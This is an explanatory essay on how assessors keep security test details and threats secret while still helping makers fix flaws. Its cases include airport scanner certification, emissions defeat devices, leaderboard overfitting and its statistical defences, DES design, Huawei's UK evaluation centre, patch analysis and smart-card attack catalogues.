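The American assessor is the Transportation Security Laboratory in Atlantic City. Its test director, Lee Spanier, told Federal News Network that his staff turn TSA's standard into a "challenge matrix", a list of scenarios such as an object hidden in a ski boot or strapped to an ankle. TSA confirms that the list represents its standard fairly. A typical test may include thousands of scenarios and take one to eight weeks. The laboratory also runs harmless bags or mock passengers through the machine to measure false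 alarms. It then sends a recommendation to TSA, which issues the certification letter.

Spanier could recall perhaps one manufacturer that passed on the first attempt, so what the others are told matters a good deal. Krenzien's *Transportation Security Laboratory Overview* describes certification as pass or fail, with in-depth briefings for the government customer and "minimal briefings to technology developers".

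Developers get most of their help before certification, during readiness testing, when a separate team at the laboratory tries the machine and briefs the developer in depth. Hallowell (2008), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress that readiness testing could take several months to a year, compared with a few weeks for certification. The laboratory would present bombs concealed in increasingly difficult ways, and the developer would refine its hardware and software until the machine found them.

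European test centres tell manufacturers more after a test. The official letter to a manufacturer whose equipment failed gives only the outcome, but the test centre also holds a debriefing, where it reads out provisional detection rates under coded threat names without providing them in writing. According to ECAC, the maker of a liquid scanner hears the rates for the three threats its scanner detected best and the three it detected worst, broken down by container material and fill level.

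Manufacturers may be able to work out some of what the codes hide. A manufacturer that knows its scanner struggles with dense liquids in glass can guess what sort of liquid the code with the worst result stands for, and it can refine the guess if the codes stay the same from one test to the next. For hold luggage scanners, the debriefing includes detection rates at 0.75, 1 and 2 times a quantity that ECAC labels TQ, presumably the threat quantity. An engineer who has measured how the scanner's detection rate rises with the mass of a similar material could compare the two curves and estimate TQ. This matters little if the engineer's cleared colleagues already know the figure, but the engineer could learn something that the company's security officer is not allowed to disclose to them.

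### Emissions tests that car makers could not rehearse

Car makers, by contrast, know the official US emissions test in full. A car on rollers follows a published schedule of speeds while a laboratory collects its exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and it ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting a defeat device and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had first noticed the discrepancy when they measured exhaust with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

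A week after the accusation, the EPA notified all manufacturers in writing that it might test any vehicle under driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. It did not tell them what the extra tests were.

Within weeks, the tests led the EPA to issue a second notice of violation to Volkswagen, in November 2015, this time over its 3-litre diesels. One second after the opening phases of the official test would have finished, the engine began switching to a mode that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen initially denied the allegation, but later that month it told the EPA that the software was in all its American 3-litre diesels since the 2009 model year.

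In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight pieces of engine software in about 104,000 Jeeps and Ram pickups. At highway speed, one of them shut off exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. The agency said its expanded testing had revealed the vehicles' higher emissions. Fiat Chrysler settled the civil case in 2019, and its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022. Tests by the EPA and California also found at least 16 undisclosed software features in Mercedes-Benz diesel vehicles. Daimler denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2020 to a settlement worth about $1.5 billion, covering some 250,000 vehicles.

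This is good evidence that an undisclosed test can catch software written to cheat a disclosed one. It is weaker evidence about how many defeat devices remain undetected, because nobody has a full list of them. The EPA also had an easier task than TSA. Its tests were secret, but it had publicly required pollution controls to work in ordinary driving, apart from limited exceptions that the manufacturer discloses. An honest car maker could therefore comply without knowing which roads or temperatures the EPA would choose, whereas a scanner maker has to be told something about an explosive to build a machine that detects it.

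The EPA's tests also become less secret when it uses the results. To accuse Fiat Chrysler, it had to describe what the software did and when, and other manufacturers could read the notice. The EPA therefore needs to keep varying its tests.

### How much a pass or fail can reveal

Suppose a scanner must raise an alarm for a certain explosive at or above some secret mass, between 100 and 1,000 grams. The manufacturer can set a threshold and have the scanner ignore anything lighter. The scanner passes if the threshold is at or below the secret mass and fails if it is higher.

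The manufacturer submits a machine set to 550 grams. A pass means that the secret mass is at least 550, so it tries 775 next, and after a failure it would try 325. Each result halves the remaining range:

| Results received | Width of the remaining range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 g |
| 1 | 450 g |
| 3 | 112.5 g |
| 5 | 28.1 g |
| 9 | 1.8 g |
| 10 | 0.9 g |

No better plan for choosing submissions could do much better. Ten pass-or-fail results can form 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences. Under any plan, each sequence leads the manufacturer to one conclusion, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. In general, *k* results distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. In information theory terms, each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit.

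A pass-or-fail result gives the manufacturer less information if it was predictable. A manufacturer that is 95 per cent sure of passing learns only about 0.29 bits on average. A detection rate reported to the nearest percentage point can carry more, up to 6.7 bits, because it has 101 possible values. A debriefing with separate rates for 20 threats could in principle carry 133 bits.

Ten attempts at certification would be conspicuous and, by Spanier's figures for the length of a test, would take between 10 and 80 weeks of laboratory time. Real detectors are also inconsistent, so a machine set close to the secret mass might pass or fail by luck, and the manufacturer would have to repeat some tests. But rival firms could share the work by pooling their results, so the bound has to include every result they exchange.

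The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm. The police in the museum example would mind very much if one failed door revealed that burglars had such a cutter at all, which takes only one bit. They might not mind if a door maker narrowed down the cutter's power a little, even though that could take several bits.

### Beating a hidden test by guessing

Certification against explosives is expensive, so test centres have a reason to reuse their data. When a manufacturer changes only the detection software, ECAC offers a simulator re-test, which runs the new software on raw data recorded during an earlier full test of identical hardware. Nobody has to handle the explosives again. However, each re-test uses the same hidden scans, so a developer who keeps adjusting the software in response to its results may end up fitting it to those particular scans. This problem, called adaptive overfitting,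 can happen even if the developer never sees the scans.

In an extreme example, a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no items, and a contestant with no skill submits 400 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. The contestant learns the score of each sheet and reverses every answer on any that scored below half, so a score of 49.7 per cent becomes 50.3. The contestant then submits a final sheet that gives the majority answer of the 400 sheets for each item. It will score about 56 per cent, but the contestant's true skill is still 50 per cent, because answers to new items would still be coin tosses.

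The derivation needs only the behaviour of coin tosses:

1. A random sheet gets 5,000 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 50 (half the square root of 10,000).
2. Reversing the bad sheets makes every deviation positive. For a bell-shaped distribution the average size of a deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 items. Each sheet is now right on about 5,040 items, or 50.4 per cent.
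3. On any one item, 400 sheets therefore give about 201.6 correct votes on average instead of 200. The standard deviation of the vote is 10 (half the square root of 400).
4. The majority is right when the correct votes exceed 200. The average is 0.16 standard deviations above that line, and a bell curve puts about 56 per cent of outcomes on the right side of it.

For *k* random sheets and *n* items, with *k* much smaller than *n*, the same steps give a simple formula:

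reported score ≈ 1/2 + √(k/n)/π

With 400 sheets and 10,000 items, the square root is 0.2 and the gain is 6.4 percentage points. Choosing the best of the 400 sheets would give only about 51.5 per cent, so most of the gain comes from combining them.

The contestant used only one bit from each of the 400 scores, whether it was above or below half. Rounding the scores would therefore do little to stop the attack unless it hid that bit. A contestant who is told exact scores and has unlimited attempts can get every answer right by changing one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the score, which reveals the correct answer, so 10,000 changes are enough.

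Ordinary statistical margins don't allow for this. If the contestant had fixed all 400 sheets in advance, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that every score was within about 2.2 points of the truth. The majority vote's score is more than 6 points out because the contestant built the vote from the earlier scores. An honest developer can produce a weaker form of this effect by trying many small changes and keeping each one that improves the hidden score.

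### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of data that the assessor keeps back for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), found a way to answer many questions about one holdout while limiting this kind of overfitting. The developer has a separate training set drawn from the same source. For each version of the software, the assessor does the following:

1. Compute the software's score on the training set and on the holdout.
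2. Compare the gap between them with a tolerance, for example 4 percentage points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, report the training score. The developer could have calculated this already, so it learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, report the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering and collect a new holdout.

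The coin-tossing contestant now submits random guessing rules that the assessor can apply to both sets. Every rule scores close to 50 per cent on each set, so the contestant receives only training scores. A majority vote built from those scores gets about 56 per cent on a training set of 10,000 items, but only about 50 per cent on the holdout. This gap exceeds the tolerance, so the assessor reports a score close to 50 per cent.

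With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the software's true performance until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and at most roughly in proportion to the budget for overfitted ones, so a developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The proof of this guarantee relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single item can affect the answers.

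Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on 10,000 records of random data, where no rule could truly exceed 50 per cent accuracy. A developer who reused an ordinary holdout to choose 500 attributes that looked useful appeared to reach about 63 per cent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

The method needs a training set from the same source, but a scanner developer who isn't allowed to see data on a secret explosive would have to train on a stand-in. Scores on the stand-in and the real explosive could then differ because the materials differ, even if the software had not overfitted, and each such difference would use up some of the budget. The method therefore suits a company whose cleared staff hold some real data better than one that works only with a stand-in such as clay.

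### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt, in *The Ladder* (2015), designed a simpler defence for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit answers and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. It needs no training set. The organisers choose a step size and then apply two rules to each submission:

1. If its hidden score beats the contestant's best reported score by more than the step, round the new score to the nearest step and report it.
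2. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

With a step of 1 percentage point, the coin-tossing contestant's first sheet will probably appear as 50 per cent. A later sheet must exceed 51 to change the board, and about one random sheet in 44 will. After that, a sheet must exceed 52, which is four standard deviations above the average, and the remaining sheets will almost certainly fall short. The contestant can identify one or two lucky sheets but can't tell which of the others were slightly above or below half, so the majority vote has almost no information to use.

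The bit bound explains why this works for any strategy. A score that must rise by a full point each time can change at most about 100 times between 0 and 100 per cent, however many submissions the contestant makes. A list of when the score changed and what each new score was describes everything the contestant has learned. That list is short, so there are relatively few histories the contestant could have adapted to.

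Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the score on the board stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. With a suitable step, the error is at most of the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for *k* submissions and *n* hidden items. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, which is the attraction of the method. At 10,000 items the guarantee is nevertheless loose. If the unstated constant is one, 400 submissions give an error of up to 11 or 12 points, more than the 6 points that the guessing attack achieves against an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee becomes valuable when there are far more submissions. A million would raise it only to about 13 points, while an ordinary leaderboard with exact scores would have lost all its answers long before.

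The Ladder provides no guarantee about submissions that fall short of the best. A developer who tried a new scanner algorithm that made detection much worse would just see the old score again.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Evidence from machine learning suggests that ordinary developers overfit much less than the coin-tossing contestant. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants there see their scores on one part of the hidden data while they work, and the organisers use scores on another part for the final ranking. The two sets of scores generally agreed well, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

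Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models kept nearly the same ranking, and those with the best old scores tended to lose the least. The researchers thought slightly harder images were a more likely cause of the drop than severe overfitting. If developers had merely been fitting the old test, the latest improvements should have shrunk or disappeared on the new one.

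This is reassuring about honest developers with a large test, but it doesn't cover anyone trying to exploit the scores. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet competition found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit was two submissions a week. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu dismissed its leader. The extra attempts may have improved the score only slightly, but only fractions of a percentage point separated the leading teams.

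Scanner certification probably lies between these cases. Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to pass, but far fewer opportunities to try. A hidden set of a few thousand scans is also smaller than many competition tests, and by the formula above, reducing a test set to a quarter of its size doubles the gain from the same number of guesses.

### What each defence costs an honest designer

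The assessor can limit attempts, make results coarser or use fresh tests. These defences protect against different things, as the two worked examples show:

| Defence | Finding the secret mass | Guessing on 10,000 items | Cost to an honest designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts only | Leaves a range of at least 112 g | Gains less than 1 point | A trivial fault can waste an attempt |
| Pass or fail only | Ten results still find it | Gains nothing if the pass mark is well above 50% | No indication of what failed, or by how much |
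| Fresh items, same standard | No protection | Gains nothing | Longer waits, higher fees and scores that vary with the items |

Limiting attempts is the only one of the three that helps in both examples. ECAC does this within each test. Each test begins with a small-scale scoping test, and a manufacturer that fails may make one attempt at changes before trying again. Otherwise, the manufacturer can stop or pay for the full test anyway to get the data and the debriefing. The manufacturer also trains the test centre's staff on the machine beforehand, which should reduce the number of attempts lost to operator error.

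Fees are a weaker limit. ECAC charges an administrative fee of €4,880 for a full test and €3,253 for a simulator re-test, each covering up to three configurations, and the test centre adds its own charges. A large manufacturer could afford many attempts more easily than a small one, even if the small one had a better idea.

Coarse results are easy for the assessor to provide but give the designer little guidance. If a scanner fails, its maker can't tell whether to improve the X-ray detector, rewrite the software or replace a faulty cable. Reporting only whether a design reached the pass mark doesn't always prevent overfitting either. A developer whose software is close to the mark can make small random changes and see which ones pass, much as the contestant learned which sheets were above half.

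Fresh tests are the most direct remedy for overfitting, because a developer can't adapt to items that the assessor has not yet chosen. Their results can still reveal the secret minimum mass of explosive, since it stays the same in every new set of bags. Fresh tests also take the laboratory time and money, and an honest developer whose score falls from 91 to 90 per cent may not know whether the software got worse or the new bags were harder to screen.

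A single test result can also become out of date. GAO reported that when government testers examined scanners in airports in 2015 and 2016, some trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners no longer met their requirements. European test results have no expiry date, although a machine leaves the current list when its standard becomes obsolete. Retesting deployed machines with new items would catch both worn parts and software tuned only to the original test.

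An assessor can often help the designer without revealing much about the threat. False alarms are the easiest case, because the bags that cause them contain nothing secret. A laboratory could tell a developer that its scanner gave false alarms on jars of peanut butter, and hand over the scans, while keeping the permitted number of false alarms classified. The laboratory should then use different harmless bags for the next test. ECAC already lets its test centres discuss causes of false alarms, malfunctions and problems with handling.

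Missed explosives are harder to discuss. The laboratory might choose one explanation from a public list of eight, such as a poor image near the edge of the tunnel or failure when objects overlap. This choice reveals at most three bits of information, compared with up to 133 for the detection rates of 20 threats. The engineers can then reproduce the fault with a harmless object. If the fault depends on the explosive itself, a cleared employee could read the full result and direct the repair, as the British contractors did for CGN's reactor.

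The American practice of separating readiness tests from certification is another compromise. A developer gets detailed help with one set of concealed bombs during readiness testing, and only a pass or fail result on another set during certification. This works well if the two sets represent the same standard but differ in everything else. If the laboratory reuses hiding places, the developer will have already practised on them, and a pass will be weaker evidence that the scanner would detect a bomb hidden somewhere else.

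## Why software flaws usually have to be disclosed to be fixed

A software flaw is a fault in how one program handles one kind of input, so its programmers usually have to be told what the flaw is to fix it. The same explanation would normally let someone else exploit it. An explosive, by contrast, exists independently of the scanner that failed to detect it, so a laboratory can often help the scanner's maker without describing the explosive.

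### The argument in four steps

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could give several reactor vendors the same description of an aircraft impact without knowing anything about their buildings, and each vendor could apply it to its own walls.

Now suppose the museum fits an electronic lock to its strongroom. An informant tells the police that typing a 65-character code opens the lock. The lock's software sets aside memory for only 64 characters, so the last one overwrites the neighbouring value, which happens to record whether the door is locked. Typing 65 characters into another maker's lock does nothing.

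The argument that the police must tell the maker goes as follows:

1. The maker can repair the lock only by changing what its software does with the inputs that make it fail.
2. To choose the right change, the programmers must know which inputs those are and where in the program the failure happens.
3. The input and the place where it fails are the whole of the secret. Anyone who knows both can open the door.
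4. The police therefore cannot have the flaw repaired and also keep it from the maker.

Which wall of a reactor would give way is, like a software flaw, a fact about one design, but a vendor can calculate it for itself once it has the force of the impact. Nobody can give a programmer anything equivalent, because the general threat to a program, that an attacker may send it any input, is already public. "The lock must stay shut whatever anyone types" is a sound derived requirement, but it hardly helps, because the maker presumably believed that its lock already met it.

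Safety margins don't carry over well to software either. An engineer who is unsure of the load on a structure can add steel, but software that handles 64 characters correctly may fail completely at 65, and testing it a thousand more times at 64 gives no protection against that failure.

The claim that programmers need both the input and the location is the weakest part of the argument. They can search for a flaw themselves, and a hint makes the search shorter:

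| What the police tell the maker | What the maker can do | What a burglar who overhears learns |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a serious flaw | Test or rewrite everything | That it is worth looking for one |
| The flaw is in the code-entry program | Test or rewrite that program | To start at the keypad |
| Long codes cause it | Check every length limit | Enough to find it in an afternoon |
| A code of 65 characters opens the door | Correct one line | How to open the door |

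A hint is worth more to the maker than to the burglar, because the maker can read the program and the burglar may have only a keypad. So if the police are worried about someone intercepting the message, they can reasonably say less. If they distrust the maker, a hint protects very little, since competent programmers will follow it to the flaw and end up knowing what the police know. (A maker that put the fault there on purpose, as some car makers did with their defeat devices, needs no description to remove it.)

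### Repairs that need less explanation

Programmers can sometimes remove a flaw that nobody has described to them. They might check the length of every input, or rewrite a lock's software in a programming language that prevents one value from overwriting the next. This general hardening requires only the public knowledge that such mistakes are common, and it can eliminate a whole class of flaws. But it doesn't catch logic errors, such as a lock that still accepts yesterday's entry code, and rewriting old software is expensive and introduces new mistakes.

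The police could also advise the maker to stop using a particular component, such as a code-reading module bought from another firm. The maker could then replace the module without being told what is wrong with it. This works only if there is a substitute without the flaw, and naming the component already gives the maker a fairly good hint about what the flaw is.

The museum could instead put a small device in front of the lock that rejects any code longer than 20 characters. It could do this without telling the maker. But whoever chooses the rule must know enough about the flaw to do so, and a rule broad enough to hide its purpose may block honest users. The flaw also stays in the lock, so anyone who gets round the filter can still exploit it.

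All of these have worked to some extent. The best-known example of hardening for a secret reason is a cipher from the 1970s.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began when a bank asked IBM to protect messages to and from its cash machines. IBM's design became a US national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for some of its details. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, gave those reasons in a 1994 journal article, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

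DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit secret key, over 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, and without them anyone could break it with simple algebra.

The secret was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker arranges for the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference between them instead of the messages themselves. Just before each S-box, the cipher combines message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are the corresponding bits of the two messages and *k* is the key, then

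(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. If that S-box tends to turn the difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict the difference going into the next round, and so on through the cipher. A pair of messages that ends with the predicted difference probably followed the predicted path, and the attacker can use that pair to deduce part of the key.

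IBM defended against this by making every such prediction unreliable. For any given input difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs. IBM required that at most eight of them lead to the same output difference, so a prediction about one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules on the S-boxes and the wiring between them make a difference spread, so the attacker usually has to predict at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average.

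One pattern remained more promising for the attacker. It involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The team arranged the S-boxes to make the best version of this pattern as unlikely as it could, and reached a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 0.0043

for each pair of rounds. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the cryptographers who published the attack on DES in the early 1990s, found a way to avoid predicting some of the rounds, which left about 12. The pattern must then succeed six times in a row, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10^14 tries. That is also the number of chosen messages they estimated an attacker would need, and it comes to more than a million gigabytes that the victim's own machine would have to encrypt.

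Coppersmith says that the IBM team knew of the attack by 1974. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and reduced an American advantage. By 1976 outside cryptographers had worked out several of the rules by studying the published tables, but the method did not appear in the open literature until about 1990.

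DES fits the four-step argument because the design owner knew why the cipher was being strengthened, even though the reason was kept from the public. An encyclopaedia entry hosted by the digital library SolarSPELL quotes a declassified NSA history, according to which the agency gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a clearance and worked with the company to strengthen the S-boxes. Tuchman remembered it differently and insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". On either account, the people who could change the S-boxes understood the attack, while users and outside cryptographers did not.

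The secret was also unusual because differential cryptanalysis is a general method rather than a fault in one program, so the defence could be stated as a rule for S-boxes that didn't yet exist. If IBM hadn't known about the method, the NSA could in principle have told it "no more than eight pairs out of 32", and IBM could have complied without knowing why. That would have been a derived requirement much like the ones for electromagnetic pulses. This was possible because DES was still being designed. If banks had already installed a weak version, changing the S-boxes would have shown attackers where to look.

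A list of rules also protects only against the attacks its writer had in mind. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needed about a tenth as much text. One of IBM's rules happened to make this attack harder. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stronger version would have helped more and that, as far as he could recall, the team hadn't used it. He still considered the attack impractical.

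Because the reasons for the S-boxes' design were secret, many people suspected that the S-boxes concealed a trap door. Coppersmith wrote his article partly to dispel that idea. He acknowledged that he was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's results support him. The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA history also records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key. The short key turned out to be the practical weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

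Users now have less reason to trust unexplained official choices. In 2006 the US standards agency approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that used constants of unexplained origin. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret key for predicting the generator's output. The agency withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had made the suspicion that someone had done so much stronger.

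### Cleared staff inside Huawei

China General Nuclear (CGN) had to satisfy a British threat document that its engineers could not read. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had an almost opposite arrangement with the British government. It gave its source code to security-cleared staff in the UK, who looked for flaws and told Huawei what they found.

The staff worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and agreed its annual budget. The staff, 39 of them at the end of 2020, needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services.

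In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could be independent of Huawei while it paid them, and recommended that they work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, instead. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), which summarises the National Security Adviser's subsequent review, accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but concluded that it was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Confidentiality agreements between Huawei and hundreds of its suppliers would have been an obstacle for outsiders. However, the review gave GCHQ the lead in senior appointments and recommended an oversight board, which began work in 2014 with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

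The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* lists three parties that the centre told at the same time when it found a flaw. They were the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, which assessed the risk to the country; the affected network operators; and Huawei's headquarters, including its research and development staff, who had to repair the flaw. Although the British government did not fully trust Huawei and had security-cleared staff finding its mistakes, it still told the company about them because nobody else could correct the code.

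As an exception, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance while British operators assessed the danger and protected their networks, as it did in 2019. A delay like this gives defenders some time but doesn't get the flaw repaired.

### What the centre found, and how Huawei fixed it

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband networks. The code that handled messages from users was so poor that operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". These may well have been the flaws that the centre temporarily withheld from Huawei. Huawei repaired them, but introduced another major flaw while doing so. The NCSC then required it to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security.

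That rewrite was a form of general hardening. An order to replace a section of code identifies the bad section but doesn't require anyone to describe each fault in it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had rewritten some of the code, and the centre had examined it again for new flaws. Even when Huawei knew what was wrong, the centre evidently could not rely on it to get the repair right.

Replacing a component took longer. Many Huawei circuit boards in British networks used an old operating system from another company, whose mainstream support was about to end. The NCSC needed no secret flaw to object to this, because unsupported software becomes more dangerous as people discover new faults in it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, 18 months passed before the work on the networks began. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report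 2021* (2021) gives the later progress:

| Affected boards | Share |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Updated or replaced during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life during 2020 | 23% |
| Still to be dealt with in 2021 | 25% |

Engineers often had to visit the equipment, and some boards lacked the processing power or memory for new software. The main substitute was Huawei's own operating system, and the NCSC judged in 2019 that Huawei's plans for maintaining it were unsustainable. A customer that replaces a component without understanding its flaws can therefore end up with a new component whose flaws it doesn't understand either.

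Most operators also had something like the museum's filter, having built their networks so that outsiders could not easily send messages to equipment that didn't need to be publicly reachable. This made flaws harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones, and operators could do it without Huawei. It worked less well for the broadband equipment, which had to accept messages from users to be useful.

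The centre had another problem that does not arise with walls. It inspected source code, the text that programmers write, but the operators installed the machine-readable version that Huawei had built from it. If the two differed, the inspection might reveal little about the installed product. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station software to four British operators, so the centre had to examine each version.

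### Limited assurance and the end of the board

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the centre found more defects. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance, as ITPro's *UK gov* reported, and it used the same wording in 2020. It added that even this was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood in the UK. The NCSC blamed the defects on basic engineering and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

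In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that Huawei had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported during 2020, but that there had been "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Both findings are plausible, since a company can correct the faults disclosed to it and still write bad code elsewhere.

It is harder to judge whether Huawei's ownership weakened the centre. Auditors from Ernst & Young, who held the same high clearance as the staff, found that the controls protecting the centre's independence worked in 2020. They also found that six of its nine hardware requests had arrived late, and that the letter giving its director authority over money and hiring had lapsed in December. The board said neither problem had affected the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom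 to choose which products the centre examined. Still, the centre kept supplying findings that led the board to criticise Huawei severely in its public reports, and a laboratory under Huawei's control would be unlikely to do that.

By then political decisions had overtaken the technical work. In July 2020 ministers decided that operators must remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, after American sanctions changed the parts Huawei could use and made its new products harder to assess. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) refers to a legal direction of October 2022 that set twelve requirements for removing Huawei's equipment and services. The deadlines for the last two were the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

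The board's reports stopped appearing after 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed this to a decision by the then culture secretary. The government has since closed the board and, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". The public can no longer tell from annual reports whether Huawei's remaining equipment is getting safer.

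*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposals to extend the Huawei powers to energy, water, transport, health and other sectors. A minister could order a company to disable or remove a vendor's product and forbid the company to discuss the order, and would have no duty to send the vendor a copy. This would keep the government's reasons as secret as possible, but if the reason were a flaw, the vendor would not know to repair it, and customers outside the order would go on using the product.

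### What a patch gives away

Repairing a flaw reveals something about it, even if the vendor tells nobody. Suppose the museum's lock maker sends out an update. A burglar compares the old and new versions and finds one added instruction, which rejects any code longer than 64 characters. The burglar can then work out what a 65-character code does to an old lock, and try one at every museum that has not yet installed the update.

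Programs can do much of this comparison automatically. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) compared old and new versions of five Microsoft programs. Their software found inputs that the new version rejected and used them to build attacks on the old one, often within minutes.

A patch is therefore a derived requirement from which anyone can work back to the flaw. A burglar who learned of the requirement for a thicker plate still had to guess which cutter it was meant to stop, because thicker steel resists many tools. A new check in a program usually has one purpose, which an attacker can find by comparing the patched version with the old one. Keeping the flaw secret until the patch is released still helps, because most users then learn of the flaw and the fix on the same day. After that, their safety depends on how quickly they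 install the patch. This can take a long time when equipment is spread across a country, as the slow replacement of Huawei's circuit boards shows.

A vendor can hide a repair among hundreds of unrelated changes, but this slows down assessors as well as attackers. Huawei's patches, for whatever reason, altered large parts of its products, so the evaluation centre had to examine far more code. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers can hide a repair more effectively, because outsiders never receive two versions to compare. They can still notice when an input that used to work no longer does.

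### The smart-card catalogue

Attackers can physically hold the chips in bank cards and passports. They might measure a chip's power use to learn a secret key, or disturb it with a laser so that it skips a security check. Many of these attacks work against more than one manufacturer's chips, so it makes sense to describe them once for everybody.

European certification bodies do this through a working group usually called JHAS, which also includes test laboratories, chip makers and card makers. The group maintains a restricted catalogue, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*. A public companion document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, explains how laboratories score an attack, giving points for the time, skill and equipment it takes and for how much the attacker must know about the design. At the highest level of certification, a chip must resist every attack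 that scores below 31 points.

Like the reactor designers who read the aircraft parameters, the vendors can thus design against known threats, in their case the current attacks, before a laboratory tries them. The system works because the catalogue contains methods that, like differential cryptanalysis, carry over from one product to another. A laboratory that breaks a particular chip must still tell the chip's maker how, but it need not give the details to the maker's competitors.

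Sharing the catalogue has drawbacks. A small company or university researcher outside the group has to rediscover what the members already know, and members may concentrate on the listed attacks. Awarding points for knowledge of the design also means a chip can pass partly because its details are secret, and would score worse if they leaked. But laboratories in the group keep finding new attacks, and the catalogue changes with them, so a vendor that built only to the last edition may fail its next evaluation.

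### Screening software for DNA orders

A more recent disclosure involved several software makers and no government custodian. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in Science, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that the software could not reliably recognise toxins after AI design tools had changed much of their sequence.

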